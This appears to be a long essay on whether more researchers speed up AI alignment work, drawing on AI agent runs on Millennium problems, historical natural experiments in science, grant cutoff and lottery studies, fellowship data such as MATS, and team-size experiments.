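Some steps still had to follow others. The agents had the Euler solution before they found the Navier–Stokes proof, and if the Euler group started at the beginning, its work took more than half of the 88 hours. But AI systems can complete each step much faster than people. In 2013, Katja Grace made a similar point about better tools. If AI did every step a hundred times faster, a chain of reasoning that takes people 25 years would take three months. The serial claim could therefore be true of human researchers without implying a long wait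 when AI does the work.

Later results support this reading. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, for a flow with no outside force. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several Lean checkers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alpöge's timeline, which covers the 41 days from a related OpenAI result on October 6 to the finished proof on November 16. One mathematician led the work, although many copies of Claude can run at once.

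Hardly anyone had expected this. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and shortly before the announcement one forecasting site gave a date of 2035. Such errors are a reason to distrust confident estimates of how many years of theory alignment needs, including Soares's. They are much weaker evidence about whether adding researchers speeds up the work, because the forecasters had mainly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

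Soares could also reply that by serial work he meant the search for the right concepts, and that the Navier–Stokes agents worked on a question whose concepts were already in place. The Riemann proof may be a better test, because mathematicians had expected it to require a new kind of mathematics or a surprising connection between existing kinds. Alpöge credits Claude with several startling ideas. But the Lean proof is 17 million lines long, and Williams reports that because of its length and rough state, no one can yet tell what new insight it offers the rest of mathematics.

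### What the 10,000 agents contributed

OpenAI used groups of different sizes but didn't report how they compared on the same problem, so the result is compatible with almost any value of the returns exponent λ. A group of 100 agents would have needed the same 88 hours if λ were 0, about nine days if λ were 0.2, the published average, and about a year if λ were 1. If the problem needed a variety of ideas that only a large group could generate, 100 agents might never have solved it.

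The Euler run used a hundredth as many agents and took less time, but its problem was easier, so it cannot be used to estimate λ. Controlled experiments that give different numbers of agents the same task are a better way to do this.

Other things changed along with the number of agents. The model was new and kept improving during the run, and people carried ideas between the groups. OpenAI also moved its agents to Navier–Stokes because the Euler result had made success look likely, much as people join a field that looks promising.

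The bias towards successes applies here too. OpenAI's agents tried every open Millennium problem, and in September the company reported a solution to one. It had moved agents away from the others, so the lack of solutions is weak evidence of how hard those problems were. Before Alpöge's proof, Anthropic had Claude work on the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude failed to resolve it but produced a related new result. A complete list of large agent runs must include all such attempts, with the number of agents and the time spent on each.

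### A problem with a checker

The Clay Institute had stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely, and Lean could check a proposed proof. Both make it much easier to use many agents. A group can pursue thousands of bad ideas with little harm if a computer reliably rejects the faulty proofs. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove, but for Navier–Stokes they could compare it with the official text.

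Alignment has no such text or checker. If 10,000 agents produced 1,000 proposed solutions and an expert needed a week to judge each one, judging them all would take one expert about 19 years. More experts could share the work, but they might disagree, and they could all overlook the same flaw.

Even with a verified proof, people needed time to understand it. Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University, soon began rewriting OpenAI's argument for human readers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) explains the construction of the vortex and leaves the pulses to a companion paper. Their self-contained version, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026), is dated November 27, eleven weeks after the announcement. It replaces a long series of corrections with a finite construction but still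 runs to more than 110 pages. Mathematicians could trust the original result during those weeks because Lean had checked it. Developers who received an alignment solution from a large group of agents would have to do much of the work of understanding it before they knew whether to trust it.

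## Sudden arrivals and losses of scientists

A natural experiment, in which an outside event changes the number of researchers for reasons unrelated to how the research was going, can supply the comparison group that crash programmes lack. For example, the collapse of the Soviet Union sent hundreds of mathematicians to the United States, and the Nazi government expelled about 15% of Germany's university researchers in 1933 and 1934.

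### Comparing the changes in two groups

Most studies of such events use a method called difference in differences. The investigator finds one group that the event affected and a similar group that it did not, measures how much each group changed, and subtracts one change from the other. Suppose that foreign researchers join subfield A but not subfield B, and that the researchers already working in each publish the following numbers of papers a year:

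| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subfield A (arrivals) | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Subfield B (no arrivals) | 80 | 100 | +20 |
| Difference in differences | | | −10 |

A's established researchers probably published 10 fewer papers than they would have without the arrivals, since B grew by 20 papers with no arrivals. Without the comparison to B, the arrivals would seem to have helped.

This conclusion assumes that A would have grown as much as B if nobody had arrived. Investigators usually check whether the two groups followed parallel trends before the event. Parallel trends make the assumption more believable but cannot prove it. The method also assumes that the event did not affect B. Suppose that five of B's extra papers came from people who had moved out of A's subject to avoid the newcomers. Without the arrivals, A would have published 115 papers and B 95, the same total as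 with them, but the method would still report a loss of 10. An effect of one researcher's work on the output of others is called a spillover, and spillovers into the comparison group can make a field appear to have lost output when it has not.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied mathematics because the Cold War had divided it into two communities with different interests. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so Americans had not chosen their subjects with Soviet competitors in mind.

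About 1,050 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States, which already had 29,392 active mathematicians by the study's definition. The émigrés averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans. Their share of American papers rose to about 12% in the ten fields where Soviet mathematics had been relatively strongest, but stayed below 4% in the ten where it had been weakest.

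To measure exposure, Borjas and Doran calculated the correlation between how each American's earlier papers were spread over 63 fields and how Soviet papers were spread. After 1992, an American with a correlation of 1 published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one with a correlation of 0. Over 17 years that comes to about 2.2 papers, or a third of the average American's output. Few people had a correlation near 1, and the highest among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63, so this often-quoted third describes an extreme case. At a correlation of 0.3, the same estimate implies a loss of about a tenth.

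The loss included some of the best work. Among the most exposed quarter of American mathematicians, the expected number of papers in the most-cited tenth fell by about a fifth. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré did not show this decline, but they may have been stronger mathematicians to begin with. Young mathematicians in exposed fields became much more likely to stop publishing.

The effect on total output is less certain. The established Americans' earlier careers suggested that they would publish about 9,480 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. They published 8,875, and the émigrés added 371, which left the total 236 below the prediction. The margin of error runs from about 610 below to 140 above, which rules out the possibility that the émigrés' papers simply added to what the Americans would have written anyway. But this comparison cannot separate the effect of the arrivals from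 the effects of other changes in the 1990s, such as a slight fall in federal research funding.

In a second calculation, for 1992 to 2008, estimated total output was 284 papers a year higher than it would have been without the arrivals. The margin of error includes both no gain and a gain of 432 papers a year, which was the émigrés' entire output. The evidence that exposed Americans did worse is therefore much stronger than the evidence that American mathematics gained nothing.

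### Fixed jobs and journal pages

None of this requires a shortage of ideas. Suppose the United States has 100 research posts, all held by Americans who each publish two papers a year, and journals have room for 200 papers. If ten foreigners replace ten of the Americans, who then leave research, the Americans publish 180 papers and the foreigners 20. The total is still 200, even if the foreigners brought enough ideas for a hundred extra papers.

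Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in American mathematics departments that trained PhD students rose only from 6,008 to 6,147. Borjas and Doran also compared the ten countries with the largest mathematical communities. Exposed mathematicians lost more in countries that took in more émigrés, and in countries whose mathematicians competed more with foreigners for journal space. Ten countries are a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with competition for both jobs and journal space.

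Americans seem to have used the new ideas, since the share of their citations to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician then at Harvard, told The New York Times in 1990 that one problem had stumped him for 20 years and that nobody in America could help. A Soviet visitor knew of work on similar problems, and Diaconis expected them to solve it together. This is one anecdote, but a count of papers in journals with limited space could easily miss such gains.

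The Soviet arrivals changed who held research jobs more than they changed the number of jobs. A funder who pays for new alignment jobs increases the number, so the study gives little reason to expect that those jobs would be wasted. It better indicates what might happen if the field recruited many people while the supply of experienced supervisors and computing power stayed fixed. The newcomers might then displace existing researchers, and a larger pool of applicants would not bring a solution any closer.

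### Émigré chemists and American patents

The arrival of Jewish chemists from Nazi Germany appears to have increased American invention. In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) estimated that American inventors patented 31% more in the émigrés' fields. In a 2013 draft of the paper, they compared 60 classes of technology in which émigré professors held American patents with 106 classes in which only other German chemists did, leaving out the émigrés' own patents.

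| American patents per class and year | Before the dismissals | Afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Émigré classes | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| Other German chemists' classes | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |
| Difference in differences | | | +107.8 |

After adjustments for the age of each technology, foreign patenting and agreements between firms to share patents, the difference was 75.4 patents per class per year, or 31% of the average in the comparison classes.

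The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. To address this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when the chemists could not have chosen fields based on American prospects. This gave an estimated increase of 71%. However, many of the yearly estimates lost statistical significance when the researchers allowed each class its own earlier trend, and the draft acknowledges that the baseline may overstate the effect.

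Another reason for caution is that the effect seems too large for so few people to have caused all of it. The study identified only 26 émigré professors. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes is about 4,500 a year, or more than 170 per professor, although this counts some patents more than once. The 47 inventors who shared patents with the émigrés received only 568 patents between 1933 and 1970. However, the professors may have opened up whole areas of chemistry, and less prominent refugees also contributed.

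Neither the American inventors who already worked in the émigrés' fields nor the exposed American mathematicians became more productive. The gain in chemistry came from new inventors, whose number rose by 35% relative to the comparison classes. About three-quarters of these additional entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Borjas and Doran's totals covered only émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990, so they would not include a similar gain from newcomers to mathematics. Their separate figures on doctoral students make a large gain unlikely, though. Students of émigrés published more than others, but students of exposed Americans published less, and the net effect seemed to be negative.

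Chemistry also had more room to grow, since companies could hire more chemists and the patent office had no limit on how many patents it could grant. This suggests judging a new leader in alignment research partly by the people who later enter that leader's area. Soares looked only at whether the existing leaders sped up, and by that test the émigré chemists would have appeared to achieve nothing.

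### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

The same expulsions provide evidence of what happened to the scientists who stayed behind. Most professors were civil servants, and in April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants who were Jewish or "politically unreliable". By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians. Some departments lost several people and others lost none.

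Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. Scientists in departments with many dismissals did no worse than those in unaffected departments, even when Waldinger counted only colleagues with the same specialism. The version published in 2012 adds that even very high-quality scientists did not affect the productivity of colleagues in their department.

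Losing a co-author of average quality, however, lowered a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, according to the 2009 paper. Productivity fell only for scientists who had written with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years.

Like the alignment leaders in Soares's observations about stacking, German physicists did not speed up their departmental colleagues, even when Germany was the leading country for physics. It seems normal in science for people who work separately not to speed each other up, and each of them can still contribute a great deal.

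The departments as a whole did suffer. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the dismissals with wartime bombing that destroyed university buildings. Losing 10% of scientific talent reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical gap between a department and the average, and the effect persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the departments recovered. Dismissals of star scientists reduced output much more than other dismissals.

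Moser and colleagues, describing Waldinger's research, attribute the lasting decline to weaker recruits. This is good evidence for the part of the scarcity claim about outstanding researchers being hard to replace, but it does not show that adding people achieves little. If crowding had been severe, the remaining scientists should have published more once their colleagues had gone, and Waldinger found no such gain. German universities were also recruiting under a dictatorship that had just expelled many of the best candidates, whereas alignment organisations can recruit from most of the world.

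### Early deaths of star scientists

A death removes a scientist without the political upheaval of a purge. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. The timing of an early death is rarely related to the state of a subfield, so this comparison is more convincing than one based on resignations.

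After a star died, their collaborators published far fewer articles in the subfield. An earlier study of star deaths, which Waldinger cites, found that co-authors' overall productivity fell by 5% to 10%. But Azoulay and colleagues found that people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more in the subfield. These extra articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and their authors were often new to the subfield.

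The collaborators' losses fit the scarcity claim, since a star contributes something that close colleagues cannot easily replace. The arrival of outsiders is harder to reconcile with the claim's strongest form, that only the star could have done important work in the subfield, because outsiders produced so much of it soon afterwards. A defender of the claim could reply that writing a highly cited life sciences article is much easier than developing a new framework for alignment, and that a field with hundreds of stars is unlike one that depends on two or three people.

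The finding also bears on the conformity claim. According to Azoulay and colleagues, outsiders entered only where they met less resistance to foreign ideas, and intellectual, social and resource barriers kept them out elsewhere. So established leaders who control a field can limit how much it explores, however many newcomers there are. Keeping the field small would not reduce that control, and might strengthen it if the leaders chose who got in. Separate funding for outsiders, judged by people outside the leaders' circle, would be a more direct remedy.

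### Possible natural experiments in alignment

Alignment has also had several shocks. The most promising one to study is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Its Future Fund had become a major source of money for alignment research, and the fund's staff had resigned the day before the filing. Because the collapse had nothing to do with how alignment research was going, an investigator could compare researchers who relied on the Future Fund with similar researchers whose money came from elsewhere.

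But both groups depended on the same remaining funders. Suppose each group would have produced 50 results without the collapse, and those funders spread the shortage evenly so that each produced 40. The field would have lost 20 results, but the difference in differences would be zero. If the funders instead rescued the most promising projects, the researchers who lost funding would be weaker on average, which is another case of talent selection. The timing is also a problem, because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy, and interest in AI safety grew quickly just as the money disappeared. McAleese's two headcounts, for 2022 and 2025, are too far apart to show how many people left in between.

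The breakup of OpenAI's Superalignment team is closer to a case of losing star scientists. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and dissolved it in May 2024 after both leaders resigned. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. The resignations were therefore partly a response to how the research was going, whereas a natural experiment needs departures with unrelated causes. The researchers also stayed in the field. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and others moved to different teams or organisations. OpenAI's output could therefore fall while Anthropic's rose, leaving the total unchanged.

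Several more safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Some resigned in protest at how their employers were handling risk, and OpenAI dismissed others. A dismissal looks more like an outside event than a resignation does, but it can still be related to the person's work. It may also make the remaining staff more careful about what they say or publish, which would change their output for reasons unrelated to headcount. Only a few months have passed since these departures, whereas Waldinger followed scientists for five years after the dismissals of 1933.

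Too few people are also involved for an effect to be detectable. If ten close collaborators of a departing researcher normally publish 30 papers a year between them, a 13% fall, as in German physics, would mean four fewer papers. Random variation from year to year would typically be larger, at five or six papers. Waldinger could detect the effect because the Nazi government dismissed scientists all over the country at the same time.

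A study of departures should also include the people who join later. *Why Stars Matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2014) separated the effect of hiring a star on a university department's existing members from the effect on its new recruits, and alignment organisations could do the same. If a well-known researcher leaves, the remaining colleagues may carry on as before while able applicants go elsewhere, in which case the damage would take years to appear.

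Organisations in the field could prepare for the next shock by recording each year who works on which named problem, who funds the work, and when each agreed step is complete. If a change in visa rules or the failure of a funder then hit some problems much harder than others, an investigator could measure the delay directly. This would work only if the people affected left alignment research altogether, since otherwise the shock would just move them within the field.

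## Fellowships and grants awarded near a cutoff or by lottery

Shocks like the Nazi dismissals are rare, but every year funders turn down researchers who are almost as good as the ones they accept. If the two groups differ only in who got the money, comparing their later work shows its effect. This removes much of the talent confound. However, it measures how an award affects the winner, not how much the winner adds to the field, which is what the headcount claim is about.

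### How the designs work

Fellowship winners usually do better than rejected applicants, partly because the selectors chose people who would have done well anyway. A regression discontinuity design compares only the applicants who scored just above and just below the cutoff. Suppose a funder scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with 80 or more. Applicants who score 81 are on average hardly more able than those who score 79, because a different reviewer could easily have moved either score by two points. If 70% of those just above the cutoff work in the field two years later, compared with 50% of those just below, the fellowship probably caused most of the difference.

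Funders often make exceptions to the cutoff, so the analysis needs a "fuzzy" version of the design. Suppose 80% of applicants just above the line and 20% of those just below it get a grant, and the first group later publishes 0.6 more papers per person than the second. Crossing the line raises the chance of a grant by 0.6, so each grant adds 0.6/0.6, or one paper. The method fails if officials can push favoured applicants over the line. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of an American postdoctoral award, warns that the design does not fit many science-funding schemes.

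A lottery removes the small difference in ability between applicants on either side of a cutoff. It also measures the effect on everyone in the draw, including the strongest applicants, whereas a cutoff measures it only for borderline ones. In both designs, the investigator has to follow all the unsuccessful applicants. Those who apply again may be unusually able or determined, so following only them could make rejection appear to help careers.

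Where there is no usable cutoff, investigators can weight applicants so that the funded and unfunded groups match on recorded characteristics. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, took this approach in Britain. Weighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences in ability.

### Losing applicants who find other money

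*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) covers every application for standard research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. The NIH mostly funded the best-scored applications but made exceptions, so the study used a fuzzy regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants on either side of the funding cutoff while accounting for those exceptions. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

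Their explanation is that researchers who are denied an NIH grant find money elsewhere. Suppose researchers publish 15 papers in five years with funding and 12.5 without, and 60% of rejected applicants get an equivalent grant from another funder. Rejected applicants then average 14 papers, so winning an NIH grant appears to add only one paper, although funding adds 2.5.

This also makes the result weak evidence that extra research money achieves little. A loser who finds another grant takes it from another applicant, who may then take one from somebody else, until someone goes unfunded. One more NIH grant would have kept that person funded, but comparing winners with losers would not show this.

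Early-career researchers may have fewer alternatives. In a 2018 study by Thijs Bol and colleagues, which Shawna Williams reported for The Scientist, applicants just below the cutoff for an early-career award won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those just above it. One reason was that the rejected applicants applied for fewer grants. Most applicants to alignment fellowships are also early in their careers, so rejection might affect them more than it affected the NIH's established scientists. But the study covered only one award, and the winners' later grants might otherwise have gone to other people.

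### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

A field can also grow by attracting established scientists from other subjects. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied NIH competitions that set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the chosen topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

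Myers also used data on which scientists chose to apply to estimate that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change in their research, which is more than any common NIH grant provides. Closeness to a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that targeted competitions seemed to attract more productive scientists, which might more than offset the extra cost.

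If alignment is similar, funding will mostly draw researchers into subfields close to their current work. A machine-learning researcher could move into interpretability for fairly little money, but might want much more to take up agent foundations, where much of the supposedly serial work is. The NIH figures may exaggerate the cost of switching, though, because medical scientists often have specialised laboratories, while a mathematician can start on alignment theory with almost no equipment, and some people already want to switch.

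The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with about £15 million, could provide better evidence. It offers grants of up to £1 million and tries to attract researchers from other disciplines. An investigator could compare winners with narrowly rejected applicants by how much alignment work they published before and after the decision, and check again five years later, since the effects Myers found had faded by that point.

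### What funders have learnt from lotteries

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began allocating its small research grants partly by lottery in 2022. Its Fellows first check each application for quality, and about 60% of applicants enter the draw. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended small research grants*, applications rose from around 600 before the change to more than 1,100 in the latest round as of early 2025. Thomas, Barnett and Emond found a disproportionate rise in applications from Asian and British Asian researchers.

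These results describe who applies and do not measure what the grants achieve. To measure the grants' effect, an investigator would compare winners with losers from the same draw. With 1,100 applications, about 660 people would enter each draw, so a few rounds would provide a large sample. The comparison has to stay within a round because introducing a lottery can change who applies, as the jump in applications shows.

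### What alignment programmes have published

Alignment programmes reject enough applicants to run similar comparisons. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 of them, including MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. The audit prompted another programme, ML4Good, to publish its own assessment. It also lacked a comparison group, but ML4Good said it would try to include one for its next cohort.

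MATS has published unusually detailed selection figures. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. Mentors ranked 189 of them, of whom 126 received offers and 63 were waitlisted. The acceptance rate was 5.7%, down from 33% in summer 2022 according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, so a borderline applicant in 2026 was probably much stronger than one in 2022.

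MATS's figures on later careers are weaker. In 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people, or 46%, replied. Of these, 78% said they were working on alignment. The share among all alumni would be 36% if none of those who didn't reply were working on alignment, and 90% if all of them were. Nobody knows how many would have entered the field without MATS. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were keen enough to enter the field another way.

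Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, estimated that 5% to 10% of participants plausibly become safety researchers. The camp attracts people who are already interested in safety, which made its effect harder to assess.

### A cutoff study of MATS

MATS has an obvious cutoff that would be almost useless for such a study. In 2026 it scored applicants on research, technical and soft skills, and sent the highest scorers to mentors for review. But MATS (2026) found that mentors almost never ranked anyone from the bottom of that group. Scoring just above the cutoff therefore hardly changed an applicant's chance of a place, and the fuzzy calculation would have to divide by that change, which is close to zero.

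The line between an offer and the waiting list is more promising. Selection at that level seems to involve a lot of luck, since information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* calls detailed ranking among the top fifth "largely guesswork". That may be an exaggeration, because only admitted fellows have ratings. If people with weak test scores got in only when they had other strengths, the test would look less informative than it was.

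Suppose 80% of the 126 people with offers were working on alignment 18 months later, compared with 60% of the 63 on the waiting list. A study of one cohort would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If the waiting-list figure were 70% instead, the chance would be only about a third, and MATS would need about four such cohorts to raise it to 80%. A study restricted to the closest decisions would need even more cohorts.

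Reapplication complicates this further. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of the 2026 applicants had applied before. So some people in a rejected group will get in later, and the investigator should keep them in that group because removing them would exclude some of its strongest members. MATS already tracks fellows' publications and could also track those of people on the waiting list.

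A lottery would give a cleaner comparison. MATS could guarantee each mentor their first choice and draw lots between the next two acceptable candidates. When someone suggested that MATS randomise a round, Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that mentors volunteer their time and want only the best applicants. He also thought that choosing slightly worse fellows could do a lot of harm if AI is only a few years from matching people's general abilities. These objections are reasonable against randomising every place, but much weaker against a draw between candidates whom a mentor cannot rank. Thomas-Walters replied that studying past applicants would not require MATS to change any decisions.

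Another commenter, drawing on experience at ML4Good, objected that a cutoff study would miss the people with the most impact, and guessed that the best three of 15 participants often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Replying to a similar point from a different reader, Thomas-Walters argued that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field anyway. Borderline applicants are the right people to study for the headcount claim, because they are the ones a larger programme would add. But a small study could easily miss a rare success among them. If one borderline applicant in a hundred would make a major contribution, there is a 53% chance that a waiting list of 63 would include no one who would.

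### What one more person adds to the field

Even a perfect lottery would not by itself show whether adding researchers speeds up alignment research. A lottery study compares winners with losers, but the effect of an extra place on the field is the effect on the winner plus the effects on everyone else, including the loser. That total can differ greatly from the gap between winners and losers.

| What happens when one more person gets a place | Winner compared with loser | Effect on the field |
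|---|---|---|
| The winner takes a job that an equally able person would have filled | Large gain | None, if that person then leaves the field |
| The loser finds a grant elsewhere, and someone further down the line misses out | Little or no gain | One researcher more than without the place |
| The winner builds a tool that every researcher uses, including the loser | Little or no gain | Large gain |
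| The winner takes up time that a mentor would have spent on research | Gain | Smaller gain, or a loss |

The job market makes the first case a serious possibility. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026, more than three times McAleese's count of the technical field in 2025. Żurek thinks the field is mainly short of senior people, such as mentors and experienced managers. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how it had helped them, 32 named better skills, 30 a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills could help the whole field, but a stronger CV or a reference may only affect which of two able people gets a job. Either can also help an employer choose the better candidate.

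Fellowships could investigate this by asking employers whom they would have hired otherwise. Anthropic is well placed to do so because it runs a fellowship and employs alignment researchers. If its second choice for a post was nearly as good and went on to leave the field, hiring a fellow added little. The fellowship would have added more if the post would otherwise have stayed empty, or if the fellow founded a new organisation. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety group Apollo Research, has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. If he is right, the benefit of MATS includes work by Apollo employees who never attended it, which a study of Hobbhahn's own papers would miss.

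Another approach is to compare whole research areas. The NIH ranks applications within review panels, so equally good proposals can fare differently depending on the competition, and some areas receive more money than others by luck. In 2019 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues used these differences in funding to estimate that an extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, which a count of the grant winners' own papers would have missed.

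Alignment has perhaps a dozen subfields, which is too few to copy that study. An increase in patents or papers also wouldn't show whether a solution comes sooner. Testing that would require randomly assigning several extra people to one problem and measuring how long a solution takes.

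## Experiments that vary team size or the number of competitors

Researchers have often varied how many people work on the same problem, but in controlled settings the problems have been small enough to solve in about an hour. Some studies added competitors who worked separately, and others added members to a single team. Funders face the same choice when they decide whether to enlarge one group or start a second.

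### Programming contests with more or fewer rivals

TopCoder, which runs programming contests, has in effect repeated one experiment thousands of times. In its regular contests, hundreds of programmers had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems. The company split them into "rooms" of at most 20, and they competed mainly against the others in their room. Some rooms were smaller because the entrants did not divide evenly or because some people who had signed up did not appear. The absentees had seen neither the problems nor their rivals, so their absence was probably unrelated to either.

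*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) used these differences in room size, comparing rooms that faced the same problem and adjusting for the contestants' skill ratings. The data cover 645 problems and 9,661 cases of a room working on a problem, nearly all with 15 to 20 contestants. Contestants earned more points for submitting a correct program sooner, so the scores partly measure how long they took to reach a fixed result.

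Adding competitors can make the best result worse or better. Each person has a lower chance of winning and so less reason to try hard, but each added competitor also makes another attempt, which might be exceptional. Suppose each of 15 contestants has a 5% chance of finding an excellent solution. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 54%. With 20 contestants who try equally hard, it is 64%. If the added rivalry lowers each person's chance to 4%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56%. If it lowers each person's chance to 3.5%, the chance is 51%, which is lower than with 15 contestants.

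Boudreau and colleagues found signs of both effects:

| Change in score for each added contestant | Average score in the room | Best score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.63 | −0.88 |
| Problems from one area of knowledge | −8.07 | −5.46 |
| Problems that combine several areas | −2.32 | +2.19 |

The average score was about 283 points and the average best score about 314. TopCoder's designers had labelled each problem with areas such as geometry or graph theory. Problems from a single area usually have a standard method of solution, and 82% of the programs submitted for one such problem were correct. Another problem combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. Boudreau and colleagues therefore used the number of areas to measure how uncertain the right approach was.

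Five extra contestants lowered the best score by about 27 points on single-area problems and raised it by about 11 on the more uncertain problems, which spanned several areas. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but the rise itself may not be. The rise is 2.19 points per extra contestant, and the published standard errors imply a standard error of about two points for that estimate, so the true effect could be zero. The evidence that extra contestants do less harm on uncertain problems is stronger than the evidence that they help.

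The researchers inferred effort from scores and did not measure it. They did rule out the fault-finding phase as the cause of the drop, because scores from before that phase fell by the same amount. In that phase, which followed the 75 minutes, contestants could win points by finding faults in one another's programs, so a fuller room might have lowered everyone's scores. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier mathematical model and shows that some highly skilled contestants may instead try harder as rivals join, because they expect to need a better result to win.

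Most alignment researchers receive a salary whether or not someone else succeeds first, so rivalry should discourage them less than it discouraged these programmers. Competition for credit and jobs could still have some of the same effect. Extra attempts helped most on the more uncertain problems, which agrees with the models in which the first success comes sooner when attempts vary widely. Alignment resembles those problems if it is as uncertain as Soares thinks.

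### Crisis-mapping teams of 1 to 32 people

*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) varied the size of teams whose members could help one another. The researchers recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and assigned them at random to 47 teams: 18 people working alone, 11 pairs, 6 teams of 4, and 4 teams each of 8, 16 and 32.

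Every team had an hour to work through the same 1,567 Twitter posts about a typhoon that struck the Philippines in 2012. Members had to find reports of specific damage, classify each one and place it on a map. They could see one another's entries and use chat rooms, but nobody told them how to organise themselves.

The researchers checked the reports from all the teams and compiled a list of 49 genuine events. They then gave each team an F₁ score, which combines precision (P), the share of the team's reports that were correct, with recall (R), the share of the 49 events that it found:

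F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

Scores rose with the total hours that members worked. The ranking of team sizes stayed the same throughout the hour, so larger teams generally reached a given level of accuracy sooner. Larger teams did better than smaller ones even though many of their members complained that there were too many people to coordinate. Each additional person seemed to add less than the one before, but this was not statistically significant.

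People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone, judging by the number and type of actions they took. They also spent about half as much time classifying events, and more time on the easier job of discarding irrelevant posts. This happened even though their pay depended on both their own working time and their team's result.

To test whether working together made up for the lost effort, Mao and colleagues compared real teams with artificial ones, which they built by pooling the reports of people who had worked alone. Small artificial teams generally scored higher than real teams of the same size. At 16 people or more, the real teams scored higher, averaging 0.535 against 0.348. Pooling more people's reports raised the chance that somebody had reported each event correctly, but it also added everybody's mistakes and duplicates, whereas members of real teams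 could correct one another.

The artificial teams had consistently higher recall than the real teams, but they had nobody to sort good reports from bad. With an easy and reliable way to reject errors, separate workers might have done better than real teams at every size. TopCoder's automatic tests provided such a check. Alignment mostly lacks one, so its researchers have more reason to work closely enough to find one another's mistakes.

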